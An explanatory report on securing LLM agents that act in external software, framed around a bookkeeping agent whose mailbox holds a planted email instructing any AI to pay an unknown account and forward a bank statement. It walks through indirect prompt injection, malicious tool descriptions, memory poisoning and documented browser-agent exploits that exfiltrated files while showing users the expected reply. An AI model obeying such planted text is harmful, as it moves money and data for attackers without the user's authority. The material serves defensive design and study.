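# Security and access control for LLM agents that act in external software

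## How an agent acts in software, and the basic terms of access control

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model connected to software that can observe and change other applications, with the two running in a loop until a task ends. People use agents to answer email, write code, book travel and move money. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a fuller definition, in which an agent takes in information from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

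The last property creates the security problem. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent works inside other people's applications with a real user's accounts, so its mistakes take effect directly. It can go wrong because an attacker has planted text in something it reads (prompt injection), or it can exceed what the user authorised with no attacker involved (overreach). Access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which data, has dealt with similar problems since the 1970s, and most of its vocabulary also applies to agents.

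### An invoice to pay

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an agent to "pay the invoice Acme sent this week and file the receipt". Acme, a regular supplier, sent its $1,240 invoice as an email attachment. The firm's staff file receipts by emailing a copy to the accounts mailbox. The agent has four tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run on request.

| Tool | What it does | The firm's rule |
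|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Searches and opens messages and attachments | The bookkeeper's mailbox only |
| read_file | Opens files in the firm's shared folder | Reading only |
| send_mail | Sends a message from the bookkeeper's address | No rule on recipients |
| send_payment | Pays from the firm's bank account | Approved payees only; at most $2,000 per payment and $5,000 per day |

The approved payees are Acme, Birch Freight and Corner Properties, each with one bank account number on the firm's list.

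The mailbox also holds a message from an outsider with the subject line "Acme: new payment details". In it, the sender instructs any AI assistant reading it to pay $1,900 to an unfamiliar account and forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The sender needed only the bookkeeper's email address, not a password. The payment is below the firm's limit for a single payment, so that limit alone would not stop it.

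*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of simulated applications for testing agents, including an online bank. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's goals in the same bank is "Send as much money as possible to" an account that the attacker controls.

### The loop, step by step

Pirch and colleagues trace the loop in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and in similar systems. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, carries out most of the steps.

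1. *Request.* The runtime waits for an event, such as a message from the user or a timer. Here the event is the bookkeeper's sentence.
2. *Assembly.* The runtime writes a system prompt, an opening text that contains the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, relevant memories and the recent conversation. It puts the user's request after this. The two texts begin a message list.
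3. *Model output.* The runtime sends the whole list to the model and adds the model's output to the list. The output may be a reply in prose or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments: read_mail, for example, with the search term "Acme" and a range of seven days.
4. *Execution.* The runtime parses the tool call and runs the tool. The mail server receives an ordinary request under the bookkeeper's account.
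5. *Observation.* The runtime adds the tool's result to the message list and returns to step 3 with a longer list.
6. *Reply.* When the model signals that the task is complete, or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the runtime sends a final message to the user.

The agent handles the invoice over several rounds, in which it searches for messages, looks at the attachment, makes the payment, and emails the receipt. The first search returns two messages, Acme's invoice and the planted one, and the runtime adds both to the list.

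Two features of the loop matter when reviewing an agent. First, the runtime's settings determine which parts of the message list appear on screen, so the user may see little of it, and the hidden parts can contain sensitive data. Second, a reviewer cannot predict the tool calls from the written instructions. OpenClaw's "skills", for instance, mostly describe how to reach a goal, and Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

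### Instructions and data in one stream

By the second round, the model's input contains the firm's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request, Acme's invoice and the outsider's message. A person would treat the request as an order and the emails as material to work on, but the model receives everything as one continuous text. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models operating directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. A database, by contrast, can accept a command and its values through separate channels, so a customer's name cannot be executed as a command to delete a table.

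The runtime can label each part of the list, and developers can train a model to give more weight to the user than to a tool's result. These measures help, but they do not guarantee that the model will follow the user over the tool's result. Debenedetti and colleagues judged in 2024 that no such technique was foolproof, and *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey by Michael and Roesner (2026), still describes the mixing of instructions and data as unavoidable in agents. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context, including one designed with security as a primary goal.

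### Where a limit can hold

The model's text takes effect at step 4, when the runtime runs send_payment. Before then, a request to pay the wrong account has done nothing. Code that runs between parsing the call and executing it can check the account number against the approved list and refuse to continue, whatever the model has read. The place where this check happens is called an enforcement point. The rule applied there is called a policy, and it maps a proposed action and its circumstances to allow, deny or ask.

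A limit written into the system prompt, such as "never pay anyone who is not on the list", makes a bad payment less likely, but only the model applies it, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text in the context can bypass such guidance. They compare the runtime to an operating system's kernel, the privileged core that carries out requests from ordinary programs. In this comparison, the model is an untrusted user and the tools are the system calls that user must go through.

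Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and they distinguish systems that have an enforcement mechanism from those that rely on the agent's best-effort compliance. Twelve of the 21 enforce their policies deterministically, through ordinary code or by asking the user to decide. Deterministic code gives the same answer to the same call every time, including the wrong answer if the rule is badly written. Michael and Roesner found no system whose developers had proved the enforcement itself correct.

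Code can also enforce only what its rules express. It can easily check an account number or an amount, but "the invoice Acme sent this week" is harder to check because somebody or something has to interpret it. If the planted email had asked for $1,900 to go to Birch Freight, the payment would have satisfied every rule in the firm's table, even though the bookkeeper never requested it.

### Principals, permissions and least privilege

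The standard terms come largely from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It describes protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard needs to know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove their identity.

A *principal*, in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, is the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. When an agent acts, it is useful to ask on whose authority it does so. The bookkeeper and the firm are principals. The outsider and Acme are not principals for payments, although Acme's invoice supplies the amount. A *permission* is one form of access, so reading a file and writing to it need separate permissions.

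Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and traced every surveyed attack on tool execution to one cause, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". The planted email fits this description because text from someone with no authority over the bank account steers a program that has that authority. Chu classified the papers without a second coder to check the categories, so the claim that every case has one cause needs some caution.

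*Least privilege* means that each program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to overreach as much as to attack. The bookkeeper's task needs one payment to one supplier and one email to one address, but the agent's tools allow payments to three payees and email to anybody.

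Two other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder recur in the design of agents. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which users soon notice, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at that part of the design.

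### Ways of recording who may do what

An *access control list* belongs to an object and names the principals who may use that object. The bank account's list might name the bookkeeper and the firm's director. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares such lists with two later methods (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). *Role-based access control* attaches permissions to a role, such as "bookkeeper", and assigns people to roles. *Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) applies a rule to attributes of the requester, the object and the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow a payment if the requester works in accounts, the payee is approved and it is a working day.

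The guide treats the two older methods as in some ways special cases of attribute-based control, since a list uses the attribute "identity" and a role is itself an attribute. The older methods are simpler to set up but harder to maintain. When nobody removes old entries from a list, users accumulate privileges. When decisions depend on several conditions at once, administrators have to create more and more narrow roles, a problem known as role explosion. Rules based on attributes suit agents better because an agent's tasks change from hour to hour. But an attribute is only as reliable as its source, so a rule that limits payments to an "approved payee" gives no protection if the agent can edit the list of payees.

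A *capability* is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that its holder may use that object. The guard accepts the ticket without looking up the holder's name. A capability for the invoice might permit only one payment of up to $1,240 to Acme's account.

### The confused deputy

The case for capabilities rests partly on an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that collected statistics about its own use. To let it write the statistics file, staff gave the compiler permission to write anywhere in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing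 information was lost.

The compiler had no reason of its own to overwrite the billing file, which its user had no right to change. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from both its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that another party can induce to misuse authority the party itself lacks. Checking file names did not solve the problem, because each new sensitive file would have needed another check. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file.

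The agent that reads the planted email has the same problem as the Tymshare compiler, but it is harder to fix. The outsider supplies an account number, the agent uses the firm's credentials, and the bank receives a valid request. The compiler's code was fixed, so a programmer could tie each write to the right ticket. In an agent, the model chooses which authority to use, and it reads the attacker's text when choosing. Capabilities therefore help to the extent that someone issues narrow ones. With a ticket for all payments, the agent can still be tricked into paying a stranger, while a ticket for Acme's account alone prevents this. Even with the narrower ticket, the agent has to take the amount from an emailed invoice, which an attacker could have altered.

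Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formalized the subject in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They proved that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different. They also related freedom from confused-deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions.

### The reference monitor

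All of these methods need a guard that works. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how to share one computer among people with different security clearances. The panel's central idea was the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

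- nobody can tamper with it
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement turned off. Treating the operating system itself as the guard also failed the test, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse completely.

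A rule in a system prompt meets none of the three requirements, because later text can override it, nothing forces the model to consult it before each call, and nobody can test a large model on all the inputs it might receive. A short function in the runtime that compares account numbers can meet them, provided that every payment goes through it and the agent cannot rewrite it. Existing agents may not meet the second condition. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so a compromise of one could reach the other.

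### Measuring a control

Any check can wrongly allow an action or wrongly block one, and any defence leaves some work undone. The measures below separate these effects. The last three use the definitions in AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.).

| Measure | Definition | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | Share of dangerous actions or inputs that a check lets through | The check allows the $1,900 payment |
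| False-positive rate | Share of harmless actions or inputs that a check blocks | The check blocks the $1,240 payment to Acme |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal | The money reaches the outsider's account |
| Benign utility | Share of legitimate tasks completed when nobody attacks | Acme receives $1,240 and the accounts mailbox gets the receipt |
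| Utility under attack | Share of attacked tasks completed correctly, without harmful side effects | The same, with the planted email present and ignored |

"Utility" without a qualifier means the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with a given defence in place.

Interpreting a check's error rates requires knowing how many of the agent's actions are dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous, and a check has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The check stops nine dangerous calls and misses one. It also blocks about 100 harmless calls, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. A user who has to review these alarms may well stop reading them.

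The attack success rate differs from a filter's false-negative rate because an attack may fail even when the filter misses the planted email. The model may ignore the instruction or carry it out incorrectly. In 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, so it should be reported alongside utility. The rate also does not measure overreach, which involves no attacker.

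Measured attack success also depends on how cases are counted. AgentDojo pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker's goal in the same application, which gives 629 cases. Ordinary code checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead the judge as well. It sometimes counts a case as lost if any one of several attacks works, which is closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

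## Agents inside applications compared with stand-alone cognitive agents

Before choosing controls, a designer needs a diagram of the agent that shows where text enters, where it is stored and which component carries out actions. AI researchers drew such diagrams, which they call cognitive architectures, long before language models existed, to work out how a program could remember, plan and learn. More recently, security researchers have drawn their own to find where untrusted material can reach something valuable.

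### Soar, ACT-R and belief-desire-intention systems

A cognitive architecture specifies an agent's memories, how it chooses its next step and how it learns. Many such architectures use production rules, which pair a condition with an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats the classic example of a thermostat whose rule is to turn the furnace on if the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off.

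Soar keeps current perceptions, goals and intermediate results in working memory, and its rules in long-term memory. In each cycle, some rules propose and rank possible actions, and Soar carries out the best one. If no action is valid or several tie, Soar reaches an *impasse* and opens a smaller problem to resolve it. Soar can then compile the solution into a new rule, so it doesn't have to repeat the search (Fan and Lan, 2026, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*).

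ACT-R gives each stored fact an activation level, which affects whether and how quickly the program retrieves it. Each rule also has a learned utility, which the program uses to choose between rules when several apply. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems update their beliefs from observations, derive options from their desires and commit to some of these options as *intentions*. The program keeps an intention until a defined condition is met, such as achieving the goal or finding that it is impossible. This prevents the program from drifting from its goal or replanning endlessly.

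Engineers used cognitive architectures in robots, military simulations and tutoring software. Sumers and colleagues say these architectures later declined in AI because they worked only in domains that logical statements could describe and needed many handwritten rules. Language models ease both problems because they accept any text and learn from training data.

### CoALA: memories, actions and the decision cycle

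The framework that Sumers and colleagues propose, CoALA, describes LLM agents in these older terms. It has one short-term memory and three long-term memories:

- *Working memory* holds recent observations, active goals and intermediate results. It persists between calls to the model, and the software builds each prompt from part of it.
- *Episodic memory* holds records of earlier experience, such as past conversations.
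- *Semantic memory* holds facts about the world and the agent itself.
- *Procedural memory* consists of the model's weights and the agent's own code.

External actions, or *grounding*, connect the agent to a physical environment, a conversation or a digital environment such as a website. Internal actions work on memory. *Retrieval* brings material from long-term memory into working memory, *reasoning* uses the model to produce new material from what is in working memory, and *learning* writes to long-term memory.

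Each decision cycle begins with planning. The agent proposes one or more actions, assigns each a value, and either selects one or rejects them all and proposes again. It then executes the selected grounding or learning action, receives any observation, and starts a new cycle. Many agents skip most of this planning. ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with tool use, proposes a single action and executes it without evaluating alternatives.

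In the invoice task, read_mail and send_payment are both grounding actions. The first brings the outsider's message into working memory, next to the bookkeeper's goal. If the agent then saves "Acme has a new account number" to semantic memory, that is a learning action. It changes nothing in the bank or the mailbox, but it may cause next month's payment to go to the wrong account. A reviewer who lists only the external tools would miss this action.

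Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to procedural memory is much riskier than writing to other memories, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Their example shopping assistant can read and write its record of customer conversations but can only read the inventory and its own code, which amounts to least privilege for memory. They also note that safety measures at the time were mostly task-specific fixes, such as removing operating-system commands from generated Python, and suggest that designers work out the worst case that a given set of actions allows.

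They also offer a test for separating an agent from its environment, based partly on who controls the material. Wikipedia is external because other people can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as internal memory. By this test, the bookkeeper's mailbox is external because anyone who knows the address can add to it.

CoALA organises agents by memory, action space and decision procedure, none of which records who authorised an action. Working memory can therefore hold the bookkeeper's request and the planted email without distinguishing their authority. CoALA also classes both the model's weights and the agent's code as procedural memory. Security analysis needs to treat them separately, because an attacker's text can influence the model but not fixed code.

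### The parts of an agent in a security architecture

Pirch and colleagues separate the model from the code around it. Their architecture, derived from existing open-source agents, splits the agent loop between two components. The *runtime core* starts each turn and schedules the next one, and it can keep credentials, session data and parts of memory away from the other components. The *agent core* handles the model calls and tool calls within a turn. A *gateway* carries messages in and out and controls who may contact the agent, for example by checking a list of permitted accounts.

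Agents store two kinds of data. *Persistent state* lasts from one session to the next and includes credentials, permissions and the text files that describe the agent's identity and tools. *Ephemeral state* includes the task queue, session history, tool outputs and logs, but a memory update can make it persistent. Agents compress long histories to save space, and Pirch and colleagues warn that planted text may survive the compression and influence later sessions.

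The architecture has three boundaries that an attacker might cross. The network boundary, guarded by the gateway, separates the agent from the outside world. The kernel boundary separates the core components from what the model can reach directly, such as tools and session logs. The file system boundary separates the core components from the host machine. Because the architecture treats the model as untrusted, these boundaries must hold whatever the model outputs.

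Existing agents often fail to meet this requirement. Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attack scenarios against four agents in their recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16, and IronClaw, the security-focused agent, was vulnerable to seven. In all four agents, an attacker could extract another user's session data and send messages to people the agent had no reason to contact.

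| | Cognitive architecture | Security architecture (Pirch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Organise memory, planning and learning so that the agent can handle varied tasks | Protect data and the host machine even if the model follows an attacker |
| State | Working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory, grouped by content | Persistent and ephemeral state, grouped by how long it lasts |
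| Who holds authority | The decision procedure, with no separate record of the user's permissions in CoALA | The user, through limits that the runtime enforces; the model is untrusted |
| What triggers an action | The agent selects a candidate in its decision cycle | A message or timer starts a turn, and the runtime carries out each tool call it parses |
| What happens on failure | Soar opens a subproblem; a CoALA agent rejects its candidates and proposes again | The loop ends after a maximum number of rounds; access limits should stay in force throughout |
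| Where software can stop an action | At the selection step, before execution | At the network, kernel and file system boundaries |

CoALA's selection step comes before execution, so it can serve as an enforcement point if ordinary code makes the selection. In some agents, however, the model evaluates its own proposals, so an email that led it to propose a bad payment can also lead it to select that payment.

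### How much the two fields overlap

Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) claim that cognitive architectures rarely address security and that work on security governance rarely considers cognitive structure. Their paper, *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, is a conceptual survey without new experiments.

The older architectures fit this description. Fan and Lan catalogue ten of them, with the problem that each one's main mechanism solves. These problems include limited memory, recovery from failure, goal drift, scarce attention and the timing of actions, but none concerns an attacker or an action the user did not authorise. CoALA has the few passages on risk described above. *Gubernaut* (2026) is an exception. It borrows the idea of specialised faculties under explicit coordination from cognitive architectures, and adds a control level that uses no text tokens and is meant to resist injection.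 But it uses this design to regulate an agent's simulated emotions, not to control payments or files.

The evidence on security research is more mixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) fits the claim. It treats agent security as ordinary computer security and recommends separating instructions from data, generating verifiable least-privilege policies, and controlling information flow. By contrast, *From Thinker to Society* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they target an agent's perception, reasoning or memory. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes a layer for the integrity of beliefs and goals. In one of its examples, an agent learns from logs that mislabel real intrusions as false alarms and starts to suppress genuine alerts.

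A few counterexamples show that security researchers were using cognitive structure by 2026, but they cannot refute a claim about what happens "rarely". So far, researchers have used this structure mostly to classify threats, which takes less work than borrowing a control mechanism from the older architectures.

### What has carried over

Fan and Lan compared the ten older architectures with eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems, up to 26 July 2026. They rated how deeply each mechanism had carried over, on a scale from D0 (a similar idea or label) to D4 (a control rule that changes with experience). At D2, a system stores the relevant state explicitly, and at D3, a defined trigger makes the system act on that state. For instance, a stored list of goals would reach D2, while a program that halts whenever an action departs from the list would reach D3.

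State stores, tools, execution loops and checkpoints are now widely available. Some systems also learn what to remember, or change their behaviour after a failure. Fan and Lan found that many of these resemblances arose independently, with no documented inheritance. One person assigned the ratings, and Fan and Lan call them provisional, so small differences between ratings mean little.

The BDI idea of commitment bears most directly on access control. Fan and Lan found modern systems that hold explicit beliefs, goals and plans, but none with a complete and portable set of rules for when to continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend or abandon an intention. They propose keeping the intention in a record outside the model. The model would produce only a proposal *p*, and a separate governor *G* would choose the action *a* from the proposal and the stored state *x*:

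*a* = *G*(*x*, *p*)

In the invoice task, the record would contain the bookkeeper's request for one payment of Acme's invoice. A later email could make the model propose something else, but the goal could change only if the governor accepted an event as a reason to change it. Fan and Lan offer this as a hypothesis to test and list ways it could fail, such as an agent keeping an outdated commitment.

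They include the Cognitive Control Architecture among the closest existing systems and rate it D3. It is a security design with an intent graph, a trigger for deviations from the graph, and an adjudicator with several possible responses. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the same parts in enough detail to follow.

Before the agent starts, SIEVE builds the graph from the user's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools. Each node stands for an expected tool call, and the arrows between nodes give the permitted order. For each argument, the graph specifies where the value should come from: the user's own words, a named field in an earlier result, or an earlier result whose relevant part is not yet known. Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the graph and runs the call if it matches exactly one available node and every argument has the expected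 value. All other calls go to the adjudicator, which calculates a score:

*S* = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × causal contribution + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

A score of 0.5 or less blocks the action, a score of 0.8 or more approves it, and the user decides anything in between. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, the three signals other than "causal contribution" can add at most 0.3, so automatic approval requires a causal score of at least about 0.71. "Causal contribution" is a language model's judgement of whether the action is necessary for the task. The model also receives the execution history, which can include the attacker's text. The invoice payment would probably depend on the model's judgement, because the amount comes from a free-form attachment that code cannot match to a known field.

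Liang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.34% on AgentDojo, where the agent completed 87.63% of tasks when not under attack. On AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task, the attack success rate was 5.94% and the agent completed 97.5% of tasks when not under attack. A simulated user with the relevant task knowledge answered the confirmation requests, so the results do not measure how well real users would decide.

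Fan and Lan also warn against treating similar features as equivalent. MIDCA, an older architecture, has a monitoring level that can diagnose a failure and switch the agent to another method of reasoning. A guardrail that blocks a tool call does neither, so the agent may try the same action again in another form.

### AgentKernel: controls outside the agent

An intent graph bases the defence on a model of what the agent should be doing. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead wraps the whole agent in a *security kernel* that every input and output must pass through. The paper calls the agent core "protected" because the kernel checks material before it reaches the core, but treats the text in the model's context as open to manipulation and keeps all the checks outside that context. The kernel therefore does not rely on the agent's own claim that an action is authorised.

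The kernel has four parts. Identity establishes who is acting and who delegated the task. Perception labels and filters incoming content. Cognition tracks the origin and trustworthiness of each item in memory. Execution compares a tool's declared permissions with what the tool does on the machine.

Zou and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that review and deploy code. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed change. The reviewing agent cannot verify who assigned its task, and the comment reaches the model. A summary of the comment then enters memory as trusted context, and another agent relies on that summary and deploys malicious code. Each part of the kernel addresses one of these steps.

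Zou and colleagues also explain why checks at a single level are not enough. A check on a tool's arguments may approve the call but miss a second program that the tool starts with greater privileges. The operating system can stop that program, but it cannot recognise a prompt injection, because a malicious instruction inside a tool's result is well-formed data. Their listed contributions are a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, but not attack measurements, so AgentKernel is better evidence for where to put controls than for how well those controls work.

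### A survey of 100 security agents

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers published from January 2023 to March 2026. It reports verifier roles in 15% of the papers, and guardrail layers and human review in 13% each. It concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

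These percentages do not apply to agents in general, because Nie and colleagues selected papers about agents that do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities, testing defences, repairing code and investigating alerts. Attacks on agents make up only one of their eleven application categories. A research agent that attacks a practice server in a closed environment may need few of the limits required for an agent that can send a firm's money to strangers. The sample also excludes commercial products that have no peer-reviewed paper, and any controls added after March 2026. Counting the papers that include a verifier does not show whether the verifiers work.

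### A map of the enforcement points

Controls can act at five places in an agent's work. The table shows what a check can use at each place and which kinds of control belong there.

| Place | What a check can use | In the invoice task | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Sender, source and raw content | The mail tool returns only messages from Acme's known address | Input filters, source labels, limits on retrieval |
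| At planning | The user's request and the proposed steps | The plan contains two payments for one invoice | Verifiers for plans |
| At the tool call | The tool's name and exact arguments | The account number is not on the approved list | Action rules, data-flow checks, verifiers, acceptability checks, user approval |
| Inside the application | The account making the request and the request itself | The bank refuses a payment above $2,000 | Account permissions, application limits, sandboxes |
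| After execution | The result and the log | A second payment on the same day triggers an alert | Logs, alerts, reversal where possible |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a control that limits what an agent can retrieve to the scope of its task. An injection in one email then cannot make the agent fetch unrelated messages from the finance team. The control does not need to detect the injection, but it does not stop an attack inside a message that falls within the task's scope.

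*AgentWard* (2026) describes a planning-stage layer that compares a proposed action with the user's authorised task, the security policies and the context accepted so far. The layer can block or rewrite a plan, or require approval. However, even when the plan is sound, the model can still supply the wrong arguments to a tool call. For example, "Pay Acme" may be the right step, but the model may later fill in the wrong account.

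At the tool call, the runtime now has the exact arguments and can still consult the user's request, so most of the controls in later sections act here. They protect only the actions that pass through the runtime. If the agent can also run shell commands, it may be able to reach the bank's website without calling send_payment.

The limits the bank enforces inside its own application hold even if the attacker has taken over the runtime. But the bank has no access to the conversation that led to a request, so it cannot check whether the bookkeeper asked for the payment.

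A check after execution is too late to prevent the action, but it can keep the result from the model, stop the next step or help staff reverse the damage. It depends on an accurate record. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they tested, and recommend append-only or tamper-evident logs that only the runtime can write to.

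## Listing the threats a design must meet

The right place for a control depends on what it has to stop. Checking incoming mail does not stop an agent from misreading its user's request, for example, and a payment limit does not keep a bank statement from leaking. Designers therefore write a *threat model* before they choose controls. It lists what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and how the harm would spread through the system.

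### Four lists and the paths between them

A threat model for an agent can start with four lists:

- *Assets* are the things worth protecting. The firm's assets include its money, its bank statements, the bookkeeper's mailbox, and the passwords and tokens that the runtime holds for each tool. The agent's memory and logs also belong here, because an attacker who changes them can influence later work or hide earlier actions.
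- *Principals* need a note beside each name of how the runtime recognises that person or system.
- *Untrusted sources* are all the places where someone other than a principal can put text that the agent may read.
- *Irreversible actions* include payments, sent messages, deletions without a backup, and grants of access to other people or programs.

Lists of possible attack sources tend to be too short. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs into three levels of trust. It classes the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. It classes training data and the databases that agents search for background material as partly trusted, because most researchers assume they are safe but some attacks go through them. In 27 of the 37 attack papers it covers, the attacker hid or disguised the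 planted text. A reviewer should therefore list what the model receives, including page code and image content, and not only what a person would see on the screen.

The reviewer next traces each path from a source to an action. The invoice agent has three relevant sources (the mailbox, the shared folder and its own memory) and three relevant actions (paying, sending mail and writing to memory), which makes nine pairs. If the firm adds a calendar that outsiders can send invitations to and the agent can edit, the number rises to 16. For each pair, the reviewer asks what the source may legitimately influence. Acme's invoice has to set the payment amount but should never set the account number. The reviewer then looks for a check on the path that works whatever the model outputs, and treats the path as a gap if there is none.

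The security firm Trail of Bits did a similar exercise for browsers with built-in agents. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides such a browser into four trust zones, lists four classes of violation, and demonstrates working exploits. It does not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure.

### Prompt injection

The planted email in the bookkeeper's mailbox is an *indirect* prompt injection, meaning the attacker's text arrives in material the agent reads while working. In 30 of the 37 attack papers, the attack was meant to change what the system did, and in only four was it meant to extract confidential data. These figures reflect researchers' interests rather than criminals', but they are a reason to guard an agent's actions as carefully as confidential data.

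Browsers give the clearest documented cases. Since 1995, the *same-origin policy* has stopped one website from reading or changing another site's content, so a person can safely open a bank's page next to an unfamiliar one. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) used pairs of harmless sites on separate domains to test how seven browsers with agents handled this rule. While summarising a page, four of the agents also read content embedded in it from a different site: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity Comet.

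An attacker could exploit this access by embedding a sensitive site in a malicious page and planting text that makes the agent copy the sensitive content into a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack only on Atlas, but they showed that the other three browsers meet the necessary conditions if an injection succeeds. The sensitive site must also permit embedding and have lenient cookie settings, although a malicious advertisement could instead attack the page that displays it. In these browsers, the protection the same-origin policy provides therefore depends on the agent resisting injection.

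Firefox stopped the attack before the agent read anything. When the user clicked a summary button, the browser wrote the prompt itself and included the main page's text but no embedded content. An injection in the main page could still distort the summary, but it could not expose another site's data because the prompt contained none. This protection reduced the agent's capability. Firefox's agent was the least risky of those tested but also the most limited, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work.

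In March 2026 the security company Zenity Labs disclosed a family of flaws it called PleaseFix. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes two attacks on Comet, Perplexity's browser. In one, a user asked the agent to handle an attacker's calendar invitation. The agent read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker, while giving the user the expected reply. The other attack misused the agent's access to a password manager to steal credentials or take over the account. Perplexity fixed the problem in the browser before Zenity published. A user who looked only at the agent's reply would not have noticed the first attack, so a control has to act earlier, for example by denying the browser agent access to local files.

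*The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026) reports that text planted in web pages led browser agents to approve access that the user had not named in the task. Such access can remain in force after the task ends, so granting it belongs on the list of irreversible actions even when someone can revoke it later.

When an input filter misses a prompt injection, a check at the tool call can still compare the recipient, account or website with the user's request.

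### Malicious or altered tools

A tool can attack the agent through hidden instructions in its description, which the runtime copies into the system prompt along with the descriptions of legitimate tools. Chu gives the example of a malicious server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent cannot distinguish the server from a legitimate one, and the server's descriptions instruct the agent to leak data. These instructions are in place before the user types anything, and they are in the system prompt, which the model tends to follow.

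A tool's own code can also behave in ways that do not match its description. A version of read_file that secretly copies every document to an outside server would produce tool calls with the right name and sensible arguments, so checks on the calls cannot catch it. Staff can review the tool before installation and pin its version, because a later update could change what the tool does. A sandbox around the running tool can block network connections that the tool has no reason to make.

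### Poisoned memory

An attacker can plant text in one session that takes effect in another. Chu classifies attacks by when they take effect: within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions, or through the model's training, including cases where no single malicious text exists. The false note about Acme's account number would be a cross-session attack.

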